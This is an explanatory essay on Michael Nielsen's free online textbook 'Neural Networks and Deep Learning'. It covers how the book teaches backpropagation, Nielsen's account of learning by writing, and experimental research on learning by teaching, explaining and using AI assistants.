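# Learning a field by writing an open textbook: Michael Nielsen's "Neural Networks and Deep Learning"

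## The book and how it teaches

*Neural Networks and Deep Learning* is an introductory textbook that the physicist Michael Nielsen published free on the web between 2013 and 2015. He and Isaac Chuang had earlier written *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (2000), which became the standard text on quantum computing. Nielsen's research had been in that subject rather than machine learning, which is why people cite the later book as an example of learning a field by explaining it.

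In November 2013 Nielsen put the first chapter online and started a campaign on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo, whose backers could read early drafts of later chapters. He told a reader that he hoped to finish in 2014 but wouldn't be terribly shocked if it took longer. He released the chapters one by one and finished in 2015. The text had a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, so anyone could copy, share and build on it but not sell it. Xiaohu Zhu and Freeman Zhang cite this licence at the front of their Chinese translation, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2016). The code was also public. Readers sent in corrections, and Nielsen thanked them by name in a *Bugfinder Hall of Fame*.

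The book has six chapters. Nielsen builds a working program in the first, *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, and explains the algorithm at its centre in the second, *How the backpropagation algorithm works*. The third covers ways to make a network learn better. In the fourth he argues, mostly with pictures, that a network can compute any function, and in the fifth he asks why networks with many layers are so hard to train. The sixth, *Deep learning*, covers techniques that get round this difficulty. In an appendix he considers whether intelligence might have a simple algorithm.

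A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds a number called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function to get its output. The weights and biases start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them using examples. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of units. In Chapter 1, Nielsen calls a network deep if it has two or more hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the output.

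The usual training procedure is gradient descent. The programmer first defines a cost, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient is the list of rates at which the cost changes as each weight and bias changes. The procedure moves each weight and bias a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, then computes the gradient again and takes another step. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the steps. Nielsen compares this to a ball rolling into a valley, though he soon drops the physics and chooses whatever rule of motion gets the ball to the bottom.

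### One problem, many programs

The text is evidence of what Nielsen understood by the time he finished, but not of what he would have understood had he spent those years reading papers or training networks instead. Still, a shallow grasp of a subject tends to show in a textbook, and readers can examine what he chose to include and leave out.

Nielsen sets out two principles in *What this book is about*. The first is that understanding a few core ideas well is better than vaguely knowing many techniques, because someone who understands the core ideas can learn the rest quickly. He compares this to learning a programming language, where nobody knows, or needs to know, all the libraries. The second is to work on one concrete problem throughout, which is recognising handwritten digits. The book uses MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of digits labelled with the correct answers.

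The first program is 74 lines of Python and uses no neural network library. With 30 hidden units, its best result is 95.42 percent of the 10,000 test images classified correctly. The last program reaches 99.67 percent, which leaves 33 mistakes, though Nielsen agrees with the program's answer on one of them. The main steps between the two programs are as follows.

| Network | Test images right |
|---|---|
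| One hidden layer of 30 units | 95.42% |
| One hidden layer of 100 units | 96.59% |
| The same size, with a better cost function and a penalty on large weights | 98.04% |
| A convolutional layer added (small feature detectors that slide across the image) | 98.78% |
| A second convolutional layer | 99.06% |
| Rectified linear units in place of sigmoid units | 99.23% |
| Extra training images, made by shifting the originals one pixel | 99.37% |
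| Larger final layers, with random units switched off during training | 99.60% |
| Five such networks voting | 99.67% |

This shows the reader how much each idea helps, which a survey of techniques seldom makes clear. Nielsen also treats other methods fairly. He reports that the support vector machine, an older method, reaches 94.35 percent accuracy with default settings, only a percentage point behind his first program, and that a well-tuned one exceeds 98.5 percent. In Chapter 6 he warns that his account of steady improvement leaves out many failed experiments.

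### Backpropagation, before and after the proof

Gradient descent needs the gradient of the cost function, which for a network with a million weights consists of a million rates of change, one for each weight. Backpropagation computes them all with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, which together take about as much computation as two forward passes. The more obvious method is to change each weight slightly in turn and run the network again to see how much the cost changes. Nielsen points out in Chapter 2 that this takes a million and one forward passes for each training example.

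The chapter on backpropagation is the most mathematical in the book and the best place to judge Nielsen's teaching. Before the proof, he defines z as a unit's weighted input (its inputs times their weights, plus the bias) and a = σ(z) as its output, where σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. He then asks the reader to imagine a well-meaning demon that can add a little to one unit's z. The demon can reduce the cost C a lot if C changes steeply with z, but hardly at all if C barely changes with z, because the unit is then already close to its best setting. So ∂C/∂z is a reasonable measure of how wrong the unit is, and Nielsen calls it the unit's error, δ.

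In the four equations below, the raised letter gives the layer, L is the last layer, σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry.

1. δᴸ = ∇ₐC ⊙ σ′(zᴸ). An output unit's error is the rate at which the cost changes with its output, times the slope of the sigmoid at its weighted input.
2. δˡ = ((wˡ⁺¹)ᵀ δˡ⁺¹) ⊙ σ′(zˡ). To get a layer's errors, send the next layer's errors back along the connecting weights, then multiply by the slope.
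3. ∂C/∂bˡⱼ = δˡⱼ. The rate for a bias is simply the error of its unit.
4. ∂C/∂wˡⱼₖ = aˡ⁻¹ₖ δˡⱼ. The rate for a weight is the output of the unit it comes from times the error of the unit it leads to.

Nielsen explains what the four equations of backpropagation imply before he proves any of them. The fourth implies that a weight learns slowly when the unit feeding it has an output near 0. The first two imply that a unit also learns slowly when its own output is close to 0 or 1, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. Such a unit is said to be saturated. By the time readers reach the proof, they have used the equations and have some feel for them. The proof itself is a careful application of the chain rule from calculus.

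The equations are short enough to work through by hand. An example network has one input with value 1, one hidden sigmoid unit and one output sigmoid unit. The first weight is 0.5, the second is 1, both biases are 0, the target output is 0, and the cost is half the squared error.

In the forward pass, the hidden unit has weighted input 0.5 and output 0.622. The output unit therefore has weighted input 0.622 and output 0.651, and the cost is half of 0.651 squared, or 0.212. In the backward pass, the cost changes with the output at a rate of 0.651 (the output minus the target), and the slope of the sigmoid there is 0.227, so the first equation gives an output error of 0.148. The second equation multiplies this error by the connecting weight, 1, and by the slope at the hidden unit, 0.235, which gives a hidden error of 0.035.

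The other two equations turn the errors into the cost's rates of change with respect to each weight and bias. The rates are 0.035 for the first bias, 0.148 for the second, 1 × 0.035 = 0.035 for the first weight and 0.622 × 0.148 = 0.092 for the second. One step at a learning rate of 1 subtracts each rate from its weight or bias, so the weights become 0.465 and 0.908 and the biases −0.035 and −0.148. With these values, the network's output is 0.599 and the cost is 0.180. In Chapter 1, Nielsen estimates the drop in cost as the learning rate times the sum of the squared rates. Here the estimate is 0.033 and the actual drop is 0.032.

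The fall in the error from 0.148 to 0.035 is a small example of the vanishing gradient problem, the subject of Chapter 5. Moving back one layer multiplied the error by the weight times the slope, 1 × 0.235. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so in a chain with weights no larger than 1, each layer back cuts the error to a quarter or less. With four more hidden units before the first, each with the same factor, the error at the earliest unit would be about 0.0001. The rates for the early weights and biases shrink with the error, so the early layers hardly change while the late ones learn. In a Chapter 2 problem, the reader writes the error in any layer as a product of such factors, one set for each later layer. Nielsen's argument in Chapter 5, which the course text *Vanishing Gradient 2* reprints, also starts from a chain with one unit per layer.

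Large weights can instead make the product grow, so the gradient explodes rather than vanishes, and it is unstable in both cases. Chapter 5 also reports accuracies of 96.48, 96.90 and 96.57 percent for networks with one, two and three hidden layers of 30 units. The third layer can't have made the network less capable in principle, so the training must be failing to use it.

Near the end of Chapter 2, Nielsen discusses how anyone could have thought of backpropagation, a question that many textbooks skip. He suggests following a tiny change in one weight along every path through the network to the cost. Each connection on a path has its own rate of change, and the total effect is found by multiplying the rates along each path and adding up the results for all paths. Written out in full, this gives a long and ugly proof, which repeated simplification turns into the short one. He identifies one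 step that took more than simplification, a switch from tracking the units' outputs to tracking their weighted inputs. A writer who had only copied out the standard proof would have trouble producing this passage. The explanation is incomplete, however, because Nielsen doesn't print the long derivation, and he admits that he is asking for trust.

In the code, however, Nielsen misapplied a principle he had explained correctly earlier in the book. He argued in Chapter 3 that the size of the random starting weights should depend on the number of connections coming into a unit, but in the Chapter 6 program he used the number of units in the layer itself. Several readers noticed, and in November 2016 he added a note saying that this was simply a mistake, and that he had moved on to other projects and would let it stand. The networks trained well enough anyway, which is probably why he didn't catch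 it.

### What the reader has to do

The book contains exercises and harder problems. Nielsen expects most of the exercises to go smoothly and advises readers who struggle with them to reread the text. He expects readers to fail at some of the problems. In his notes on the exercises, which a blogger reposted as *Neural Networks and Deep Learning_#2*, he advises against doing every problem and recommends that readers work on a project of their own, such as sorting a music collection.

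An early exercise is to show that a network of simple on-off units behaves the same if every weight and bias is multiplied by the same positive number. In Chapter 2 Nielsen proves the first two backpropagation equations and leaves the other two to the reader. He also has the reader rework the algorithm for a network in which σ(z) is z. In a programming problem, the reader rewrites the code to handle a whole batch of examples in a single matrix calculation, a change that made it about twice as fast on Nielsen's laptop. There are no published answers, and when a reader asked for them in the comments, Nielsen replied that he didn't plan to provide any.

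The missing proofs make the book demanding for someone studying alone, since a wrong proof can feel just like a right one. The book suits a class better. Veniamin Morgenshtern, who taught from it at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, put the missing proofs on a problem set. He also worked through Chapters 3 and 5 in *MLISP*, his lecture notes on machine learning in signal processing.

### What a reader in 2026 would miss

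"Technologies come and technologies go, but insight is forever," Nielsen wrote in *What this book is about*. Within days or weeks of the launch, a commenter told him that a newer design, the sum-product network, had already overtaken deep learning, and asked whether the book would cover it. Nielsen said he didn't plan to give it much room. He expected fashions to change, but thought people who had mastered backpropagation would keep up, and noted that sum-product networks could be trained with it too. Few people now work on sum-product networks, while backpropagation is still widely used. Nielsen was right to focus on it, though it was a fairly safe bet because the algorithm had been famous since 1986.

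The largest gap is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. For text and speech, the book offers a short survey of recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one step at a time. A transformer instead uses attention, a calculation in which each word's representation draws on those of other words, in proportions that the network computes for each text. Nothing in the book prepares a reader for attention, but it does prepare them for how transformers are trained. Developers still compute the gradient by backpropagation and use refined versions of gradient descent. The cost function is usually the one that Nielsen pairs with his final layers in Chapter 6, which penalizes the network for giving the right answer a low probability. In a language model, the right answer is the next word instead of a digit.

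Transformers also use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and these too are absent from the book. But a reader who has followed the two-unit example can quickly see why they help, which is the sort of understanding Nielsen promised. In a chain of such layers, the factor for each step back is 1 plus the weight times the slope, instead of the weight times the slope alone. The 0.235 becomes 1.235, so the error no longer shrinks as it moves back to the first layers.

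Nielsen's record on the units themselves is more mixed. The first five chapters use sigmoid units almost exclusively, and designers of large networks have mostly stopped using these in hidden layers. In Chapter 2 he anticipates a replacement that would avoid saturation because its slope is always positive and never close to zero. The rectified linear unit, which he adopts in Chapter 6, doesn't meet this condition, yet it works better than the sigmoid. It outputs the larger of its input and 0, so its slope is zero for every negative input. Nielsen writes that researchers adopted the unit because it did well on benchmarks, and he calls the usual explanation for its success a just-so story.

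The code is the most dated part of the book. It is in Python 2.7, which its maintainers stopped supporting in 2020, and Python 3 rejects the first program at its print statements. A patient beginner can repair those 74 lines in an afternoon, because they depend only on a basic numerical library. The last chapter's program illustrates the distinction Nielsen drew between principles and libraries. It needs Theano, a library for computing derivatives automatically, whose original developers announced in 2017 that they would stop major work on it. A reader who wants to reproduce the 99.67 percent would do best to rewrite the program for a current library.

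He ended that chapter with some forecasts. He thought that deep learning was here to stay, but that general AI built on it was at least several decades away, because the field still had so few deep ideas that one person could master most of them. He also listed simple questions that nobody could yet answer, such as how well networks would perform as data sets grew, and whether ten times as many images would help them more than it would help other methods. Developers of language models later built an industry on the effects of larger data sets and networks, which the four equations did not predict.

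## What Nielsen says about learning by writing

Nielsen may well have written *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* to teach himself the subject, but this is an inference, because he doesn't give that reason in the places where a reader would look first. In his November 2013 announcement, *neural networks and deep learning first chapter goes live*, he describes what the chapter explains to readers. In the biography on his website at the time, he said that he was taking a sabbatical to write a technical book, and that his wider aim was to create tools that help people think better, alone or in groups. In the note that replaced the book in 2026, he gives the dates of writing and what he expected of AI at the time, but no motive.

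The best support for the idea that Nielsen wrote the neural network book to learn the field is a remark about his other textbook, on quantum computing. In *Developing creative identity* (2026), an essay on what kind of writer he is, he says he has only a little interest in writing to educate or to reach a wide audience, and that relying on those aims exhausts him. He says he wrote even the quantum computing textbook mostly "to explain the field to myself". He already had a doctorate in that field, so it seems even more likely that he had the same motive for writing about neural networks, where he had done no research. But he doesn't mention the neural network book in the essay. He was also looking back 26 years while arguing that he is an explorer and not an educator, so he might have remembered the motive that suited his argument.

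Nielsen's interest in explanation also gave him a reason to write a textbook, whether or not he needed to learn the subject. In January 2014, two months after the first chapter went online, he published *Reinventing Explanation*. According to *Projects timeline*, an annotated list of his work, he explored there how visualizations, video games and interactive prototypes could change scientific explanation. His test case was Simpson's paradox, in which a statistical trend reverses when the data is split into groups.

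Nielsen also knew something about the subject before he wrote the book. He had followed AI closely enough in the 1990s and 2000s to think that human-level systems were far off because researchers had made so little progress on intuitive pattern matching. In 2012 he blogged about how a simple program can answer questions, how he had crawled 250 million web pages, and how machine learning can be used to rank search results. Without a record of what he knew in 2011, nobody can say how much he learned by writing the book.

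What he could do after writing the book is a little clearer. In 2017 he and Shan Carter published a paper on using machine learning models to build new design tools, such as one for altering fonts by dragging examples. Yet some years later, in Zuegel's interview *Michael Nielsen on visualizations, biological systems, and making a new science*, he said that he had never seriously worked on AI, though every so often he would spend a week playing with some small question that no paper answered. Modesty may explain part of this, but it suggests that he doesn't count writing a deep learning textbook as work in the field. Learning a field well enough to explain it may be different from learning to do research in it.

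### The 2026 interview

In April 2026 a podcast host complained to Nielsen about gaining a superficial grasp of a topic for an episode, then moving on and losing it. Nielsen's replies are his fullest recent account of how he learns. He said that outside physics, his learning almost always involves a creative artifact, which may be a class, an essay, a book, or a group project he contributes to.

Nielsen begins with only a sense that there is some contribution to make, and gradually narrows this down to a problem. Then he gets stuck. He used to find this merely annoying, but now thinks it may be the most important part of the process, because he internalizes what he struggles for. He has written some 10,000-word essays in a couple of days and others in three to six months. He feels the quick ones taught him little, while he still remembers some of the three-month ones 15 years later. He compared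 learners to athletes, who hope to be in flow during a match but spend much of their training stuck or doing things badly.

He also talked a good deal about stakes. When students hadn't solved a problem by the following week, he would ask whether they would have put in the same effort with a million dollars riding on it, and the answer was always no. The host thought an interview was fairly high stakes, but Nielsen disagreed and contrasted it with writing a book to replace a field's standard textbook, which he called "a really high stake". He added that people mean very different things by going deep on a subject, from reading a couple of blog posts to writing a book.

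The host found that AI helped him move faster, but he wasn't sure he was learning any better, since there is always another question to ask a chatbot instead of stopping to think. Nielsen agreed that the conversation can replace what a person ought to be doing, and said it is seductive partly because it is somewhat valuable. He didn't object to handing routine work to AI.

In a footnote to his essay on creative identity, Nielsen says that AI has made writing a better tool for thinking, but weaker evidence that the author has done any thinking. A similar textbook written today would therefore be weaker evidence of its author's understanding than Nielsen's, which he finished in 2015.

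### Reading the AlphaGo paper

Nielsen's most detailed example of learning for a project is in *Augmenting Long-term Memory* (2018), where he explains how he learned what he needed for an article about AlphaGo. He offered the article to *Quanta Magazine* in 2016, after AlphaGo, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. He knew a fair amount about neural networks from writing his book, but nothing about Go or about many of the program's methods, which came from reinforcement learning (training a program using the rewards its actions bring).

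He first read DeepMind's AlphaGo paper quickly, almost skimming, to find the names of the main techniques and any facts that were easy to pick up. He put each fact into Anki, a flashcard program, as a question and answer. His questions included "How big is a Go board?", "Who plays first?" and "Where did AlphaGo get its training data?" He skipped anything hard. Each time he reread the paper, he found more of it easy, and he began writing questions about the inputs and structure of AlphaGo's neural networks.

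After five or six of these passes, Nielsen read the paper thoroughly twice. By then some of his questions were close to being research ideas. He kept adding questions while he wrote the article he published as *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, and ended up with several hundred. The process took a few days of work over a few weeks. About a year later, DeepMind published papers on two successor programs. He had hardly thought about the subject in between, but he understood the papers fairly well in less than an hour.

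Anki uses spaced repetition. After each correct answer, the program waits longer before showing the card again: a day, then two days, six days, two weeks and so on. After a wrong answer, the schedule starts over. Nielsen takes about 8 seconds to review a card. Reviewing it weekly for 20 years would take about 2 hours 20 minutes, whereas he estimates 4 to 7 minutes with Anki, roughly 20 to 35 times less. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because few people would keep reviewing a card every week once they knew it well.

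Nielsen's more important claim for learning by writing is that people learn from making a card, before they ever review it. He calls making one "an act of understanding in itself" and says people who use someone else's cards miss much of the benefit. To work out a good question, a learner has to decide what the idea is and what it connects to. He gives the example of Telstar, the first telecommunications satellite, launched in 1962. That is an isolated fact until the learner notices that ASCII, the early digital standard for text, came a year later, so people had a communications satellite before they had a standard way to send text digitally.

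Making cards also shows a learner exactly what they are struggling with. Nielsen kept failing a card that asked for the Unix command to create a soft link, a kind of shortcut to a file. He split it into one question about the command and another about the order of the two file names, and then routinely got both right. He suspects the original card left him unsure which part he was getting wrong.

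Nielsen describes the essay as a collection of informal observations and says he is no expert on the science of memory. Knowing the answer on a card isn't the same as being able to use it, so a learner still has to solve real problems. Cards he made because he felt he "should" know about a subject, without a project to use them in, turned out cold and lifeless. In *How I use memory systems* (2023), he compares cards with teaching a class or writing an article. Those also make a paper worth remembering, but they take far more work, and he says the amount of work a class takes is both its benefit and its problem. On this view, making a set of cards is like writing a textbook, but with less work and a weaker effect.

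Writing was never Nielsen's whole explanation of how people learn hard things. He also calls classes, conversations and card-making powerful contexts to think in, meaning settings that make certain thoughts easier to have. He was interested in this long before he used Anki. According to the summary in *Projects timeline*, he discussed the Wason card test in *Extreme Thinking* (2003). In the test, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, and they tend to fail when the rule is abstract and succeed when it concerns a social situation. He then drew lessons for tough learning. In *Principles of Effective Research* (2004), he put more weight on steady habits, such as discipline and looking after one's health.

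### Discovery fiction

Nielsen most strongly recommends understanding a single result by writing what he calls "discovery fiction" in an essay of that name (2023). It is a plausible story of how the writer or reader could have found the result, told through small questions, false starts and almost obvious steps. It doesn't have to match the history, which is often too messy and too dependent on luck to explain much. The passage in Chapter 2 on how someone might have thought of backpropagation is a short example.

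He gives Bitcoin as an example. In 2013 he read the original Bitcoin paper closely several times and could follow every step, but he couldn't have reinvented the system without the paper in front of him. So he wrote an essay that starts with a very simple digital currency, little more than a signed promise to hand over a coin. He fixes an obvious flaw, finds another in the new version, and continues until he arrives at Bitcoin. Doing this showed him what each part was for and which parts the designer could have done differently. He posted the essay in December 2013, eleven days after the first chapter of the neural network book.

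In Nielsen's experience, discovery fiction is two to five times as long as a conventional explanation at the same level of detail, because finding a solution usually takes much longer than checking one. He thinks it is still quicker to read when it is done well, but the length is discouraging for someone learning a whole field. That is probably why he used the form only occasionally in his books, and it fits his choice to explain a few core ideas instead of many techniques.

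Nielsen's most surprising example is quantum teleportation, a way of transferring the state of one particle to another. Before 2019 he had written three papers about it, helped carry out one of the first experiments and given many talks. He would have sworn he knew it extremely well. He says his understanding then improved greatly when he wrote a short Twitter thread on how someone could have discovered it.

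### How well the account holds up

Nielsen hasn't presented these ideas as a single theory, but they fit together. A public project makes people hold their explanations to a higher standard, and trying to meet that standard exposes gaps in their understanding. Filling the gaps means spending time stuck, and people remember what they work out that way. Each of these claims is plausible, but some have better support than others.

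Nielsen favors writing in public because a writer can be embarrassingly wrong and has to meet the standards of an imagined audience. When he writes only for himself, he can believe he understands something better than he does. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* had a real audience, and its list of people who reported errors included Tim Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a prominent neural network researcher.

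But an author learns from a correction only by going back to the problem. When readers found Nielsen's mistake about starting weights in the last program, he acknowledged it but did not fix it. High stakes can also stop people from writing at all. In the 2026 interview he described brilliant people so set on one great project that they never produce anything, and he suspects that many of them simply want to avoid public judgement.

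The Bitcoin story is good evidence that following an explanation differs from being able to produce one. But the question that revealed the gap was whether he could reinvent the system from scratch, which any reader can ask after closing a book, without planning to publish. The teleportation story is better evidence for the value of writing itself, because years of papers and talks had left him confident and he changed his mind only after writing the thread. Still, he was judging his own understanding both before and after writing it, and his first judgment was wrong.

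His claim about being stuck has weaker support. The essays he can write in two days are presumably on subjects he already knows, so they would teach him little however he wrote them. Nielsen says something close to this about his creative identity essay, which took only a couple of weeks because he had been thinking about its subject for decades. The slow essays also got far more hours of work, and the extra time and newer material could account for the whole difference in how much he learned.

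The AlphaGo method even seems to contradict him, because he deliberately skipped whatever was hard in the first five or six passes. His experience helping people with quantum mechanics may resolve this. They often thought they were stuck on deep questions when they were actually stuck on basic notation and terminology. Getting stuck on vocabulary is mostly a waste of time, and flashcards can prevent it. Once the vocabulary is in place, struggling with the problem itself is more likely to be useful. He doesn't draw this distinction in the interview, but his advice makes more sense with it.

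The AlphaGo example doesn't show how much Nielsen remembered because he wrote the article and how much because he reviewed several hundred cards. He credits the cards and believes he would have forgotten more with ordinary notes, but he didn't try it both ways, and what he already knew about neural networks could also have helped. Spaced repetition probably doesn't explain what he remembered from the book. By July 2018 he had used Anki regularly for about two and a half years, so he started around the beginning of 2016, after he had finished writing. But he took on the AlphaGo article within about a year of finishing the book, so his knowing a fair amount about neural networks by then is weak evidence about long-term memory.

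It is unclear who else could learn a field this way. Before he wrote about neural networks, Nielsen had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had published a standard textbook. He already knew how to plan a textbook, and the calculus and linear algebra that stop many beginners would hardly have slowed him down. His quantum computing book isn't evidence about beginners, because he had written a dissertation of about 100,000 words on quantum information two years before it came out. The teleportation thread shows that an expert may still have something to learn from writing, but Nielsen's experience can't settle whether a beginner would learn more from writing a textbook than from working through one.

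These are the recollections of someone for whom writing worked, and Nielsen himself lists selective memory and a tendency to self-mythologize among the problems of memoir. He does report giving up on Anki several times before it became a habit, and abandoning an attempt to use it to memorize *A Tale of Two Cities*, but he doesn't describe a long piece of writing that took him months and taught him little. In the 2026 interview he wished for more biographies of very talented people who just missed, such as the mathematics olympiad medallists he had known who tried to become mathematicians and failed. He suspected that their stories would often be more informative than those of people who succeeded. The same goes for people who set out to learn a field by writing a textbook and never finished it.

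## Experiments on learning by explaining and writing

Psychologists have tested several parts of Nielsen's account on students, though with tasks far smaller than writing a book. In a typical experiment, all the students study a short lesson, some of them explain it, and a test shows who learned more.

### Teaching, or only preparing to teach

People who expect to teach may study differently and learn a good deal before they explain anything. Fiorella (2013), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning by Teaching and Teaching Expectancy*, separated the effect of expecting to teach from the effect of teaching in four experiments supervised by Richard Mayer. University students read a paper lesson on the Doppler effect, the change in pitch as a source of sound moves past. Some expected to take a test and others expected to teach. Some then gave a short lecture to a video camera, while the rest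 only studied.

In two of the experiments, students took a test immediately afterwards. Those who had prepared to teach did better than those who had prepared for a test, with effect sizes of 0.59 and 0.55, and giving the lecture didn't raise scores further. In the other two, students took the test a week later. By then the advantage of preparing to teach had disappeared, and students who had taught outscored those who had only prepared, with effect sizes of 0.79 and 0.90.

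An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.59 means that the average student who prepared to teach would score higher than about 72 percent of those who prepared for a test, compared with 50 percent if the effect size were 0.

Other researchers have had less success. In *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction*, Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues (2021) reviewed 25 articles on explaining to people who are absent or can't respond. Fukaya, for example, compared the same three groups of students in two experiments and found no difference in comprehension in either. The review also lists Fiorella's 0.79 as an advantage over students who had prepared for a test, not over those who had prepared to teach. Pooled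 results are therefore a better guide than single experiments to how much teaching adds.

Keiichi Kobayashi combined 28 studies in *Learning by Preparing-to-Teach and Teaching* (2019). Compared with ordinary studying, preparing to teach had an effect size of 0.35, and preparing and then teaching had an effect size of 0.56. Both still helped after a delay. In a larger meta-analysis, *Interactive Learning Effects of Preparing to Teach and Teaching* (2024), Kobayashi found that teaching had an effect of 0.48 when people had studied expecting to teach, and −0.02 when they hadn't. Across 14 studies, teaching added 0.38 to the effect of preparing alone.

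So a learner who studies first and only later decides to explain the material gains nothing on average. This supports Nielsen's habit of choosing a project and then learning what it requires.

### Explaining or just remembering

Someone who teaches without notes has to recall the material, and recalling something makes it easier to remember later. Psychologists call this retrieval practice, and flashcards rely on it. If retrieval practice explained the whole benefit of teaching, a learner could gain as much by closing the book and writing down what they remembered.

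Koh, Lee and Lim (2018), in *The learning benefits of teaching*, compared four groups of university students who had all read a text about the Doppler effect. One group then taught the material on video without notes, another read a prepared teaching script to the camera, a third wrote down what they could recall, and a fourth did arithmetic. According to the British Psychological Society, all four groups came back a week later for a surprise test of six questions, in which they had to explain key concepts.

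Students who taught from memory beat the arithmetic group by 0.82 and the script group by 0.57. Those who only recalled the text did just as well, beating the same groups by 0.91 and 0.65. All four groups had expected to teach, as the Spanish-language psychology site Psyciencia points out, so differences in preparation can't account for the result.

Koh and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from retrieval. But students who read out a script neither retrieve the lesson nor work out an explanation, so we can't tell from their results which of the two mattered. Kobayashi makes this objection in *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching* (2022) and notes that other comparisons had mixed results. Several researchers found no clear difference between explaining and recalling, while others found explaining better by 0.36 to 1.10. People also tend to learn more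 when their explanations contain more examples, analogies and inferences that weren't in the lesson, which suggests that working out the explanation helps.

This matters for textbooks because authors can look things up as they write, though they will often recall material anyway. When Kobayashi wrote his review, he knew of no data on whether people learn more by explaining with their sources closed than with them open.

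### Spoken and written explanations

The results for written explanations are less encouraging. Hoogerheide and colleagues had university students study syllogistic reasoning and then explain it on video, explain it in writing or restudy it. The video group recalled more than the restudy group, by 0.43, but the writing group didn't. In an experiment on combustion engines, Lachner and colleagues found that students who explained aloud outscored those who explained in writing by 0.67 on questions that applied the material to new situations. The speakers had elaborated more. In several such experiments, the writers used words like "I" and "you" less often, perhaps because they were thinking less about their audience.

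Unlike a textbook author, these students wrote briefly and didn't revise. Two other experiments in the review by Lachner and colleagues are closer to how an author works. In one, by Lachner and Neuburg, students who got feedback on their written explanations did better on new problems than students who got none, apparently because the feedback made their explanations more coherent. In the other, students who gave an explanation between two texts learned more than those who gave one after reading both, because they noticed what they hadn't understood while they could still study it. This is good evidence for Nielsen's view that explaining exposes gaps, and for the point that an author has to go back and fill them.

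The evidence on audiences is less favorable to Nielsen. Hoogerheide, Renkl and colleagues had some students explain a worked example about electric circuits to a real person over a webcam. These students did worse on new problems than students who restudied the example, by 0.70. Explaining to an imaginary student neither helped nor hurt. This experiment comes closest of all these to testing Nielsen's claim about stakes, and it suggests that pressure can interfere with learning. But a silent listener on a webcam puts a different kind of pressure on people than future readers do, and an author has time to recover from a bad first attempt.

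### Explaining to oneself, and writing at school

Researchers have done much more work on self-explanation, in which learners explain new material to themselves as they study. In one experiment, college students studied pictures and animations of the cardiovascular system. Some answered prompts about topics such as how the blood vessels work, while others could take notes. The students who answered prompts did better on a multiple-choice test.

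Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, presents a meta-analysis that she and her colleagues first published in 2018. Across 69 comparisons and 5,917 people, the average effect of self-explanation was 0.55. The advantage was 0.67 over learners who got no additional explanation, but 0.35 over learners who were given one. The smaller figure, from six comparisons, is more relevant to whether a person should write a textbook or read one, since a reader gets the author's explanations. It favors producing the explanation, at least when the lesson is short and someone else has chosen what to explain.

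Self-explanation also takes longer. In one experiment, eighth-graders who explained each line of a text on the circulatory system learned more than those who read each line twice, but they also spent about an hour longer on it. The effect was 0.72 in the 16 comparisons where the self-explainers clearly took more time, and 0.41 in the five where the times were about equal. That difference could be chance, but when McEldoon and colleagues gave one group of elementary school students extra mathematics problems to fill the time that others spent explaining, the two groups did about equally well.

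In schools, the gains from writing are smaller. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) pooled 56 experiments with students in grades 1 to 12 and found an effect size of 0.30, which means that an average student who wrote about the material would score higher than about 62 percent of those who didn't. The effect was nearly the same in all three subjects and at all ages. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023) gives an effect size of 0.34 for informational texts, the kind closest to a textbook.

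Graham and colleagues excluded studies in which the writing group got more instructional time or covered different content. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that the writing itself helped, rather than extra time with the material. But the children mostly wrote short pieces in ordinary lessons, where a teacher could explain whatever they couldn't work out, while an adult writing a textbook alone has no lessons or teacher.

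### When a language model does part of the work

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

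The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test, an effect size of 0.74, and wasn't significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the work, reports average scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. This somewhat supports what Nielsen says about being stuck, although nobody in the experiment was stuck for longer than about half an hour.

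Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
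| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers might already have been better learners. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes several other trials that found a similar pattern. Bastani and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-4 tutors with about a thousand high-school students practicing mathematics. Students with a plain GPT-4 tutor scored 48 percent higher in practice but 17 percent lower on a later exam than students without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable drop in exam scores.

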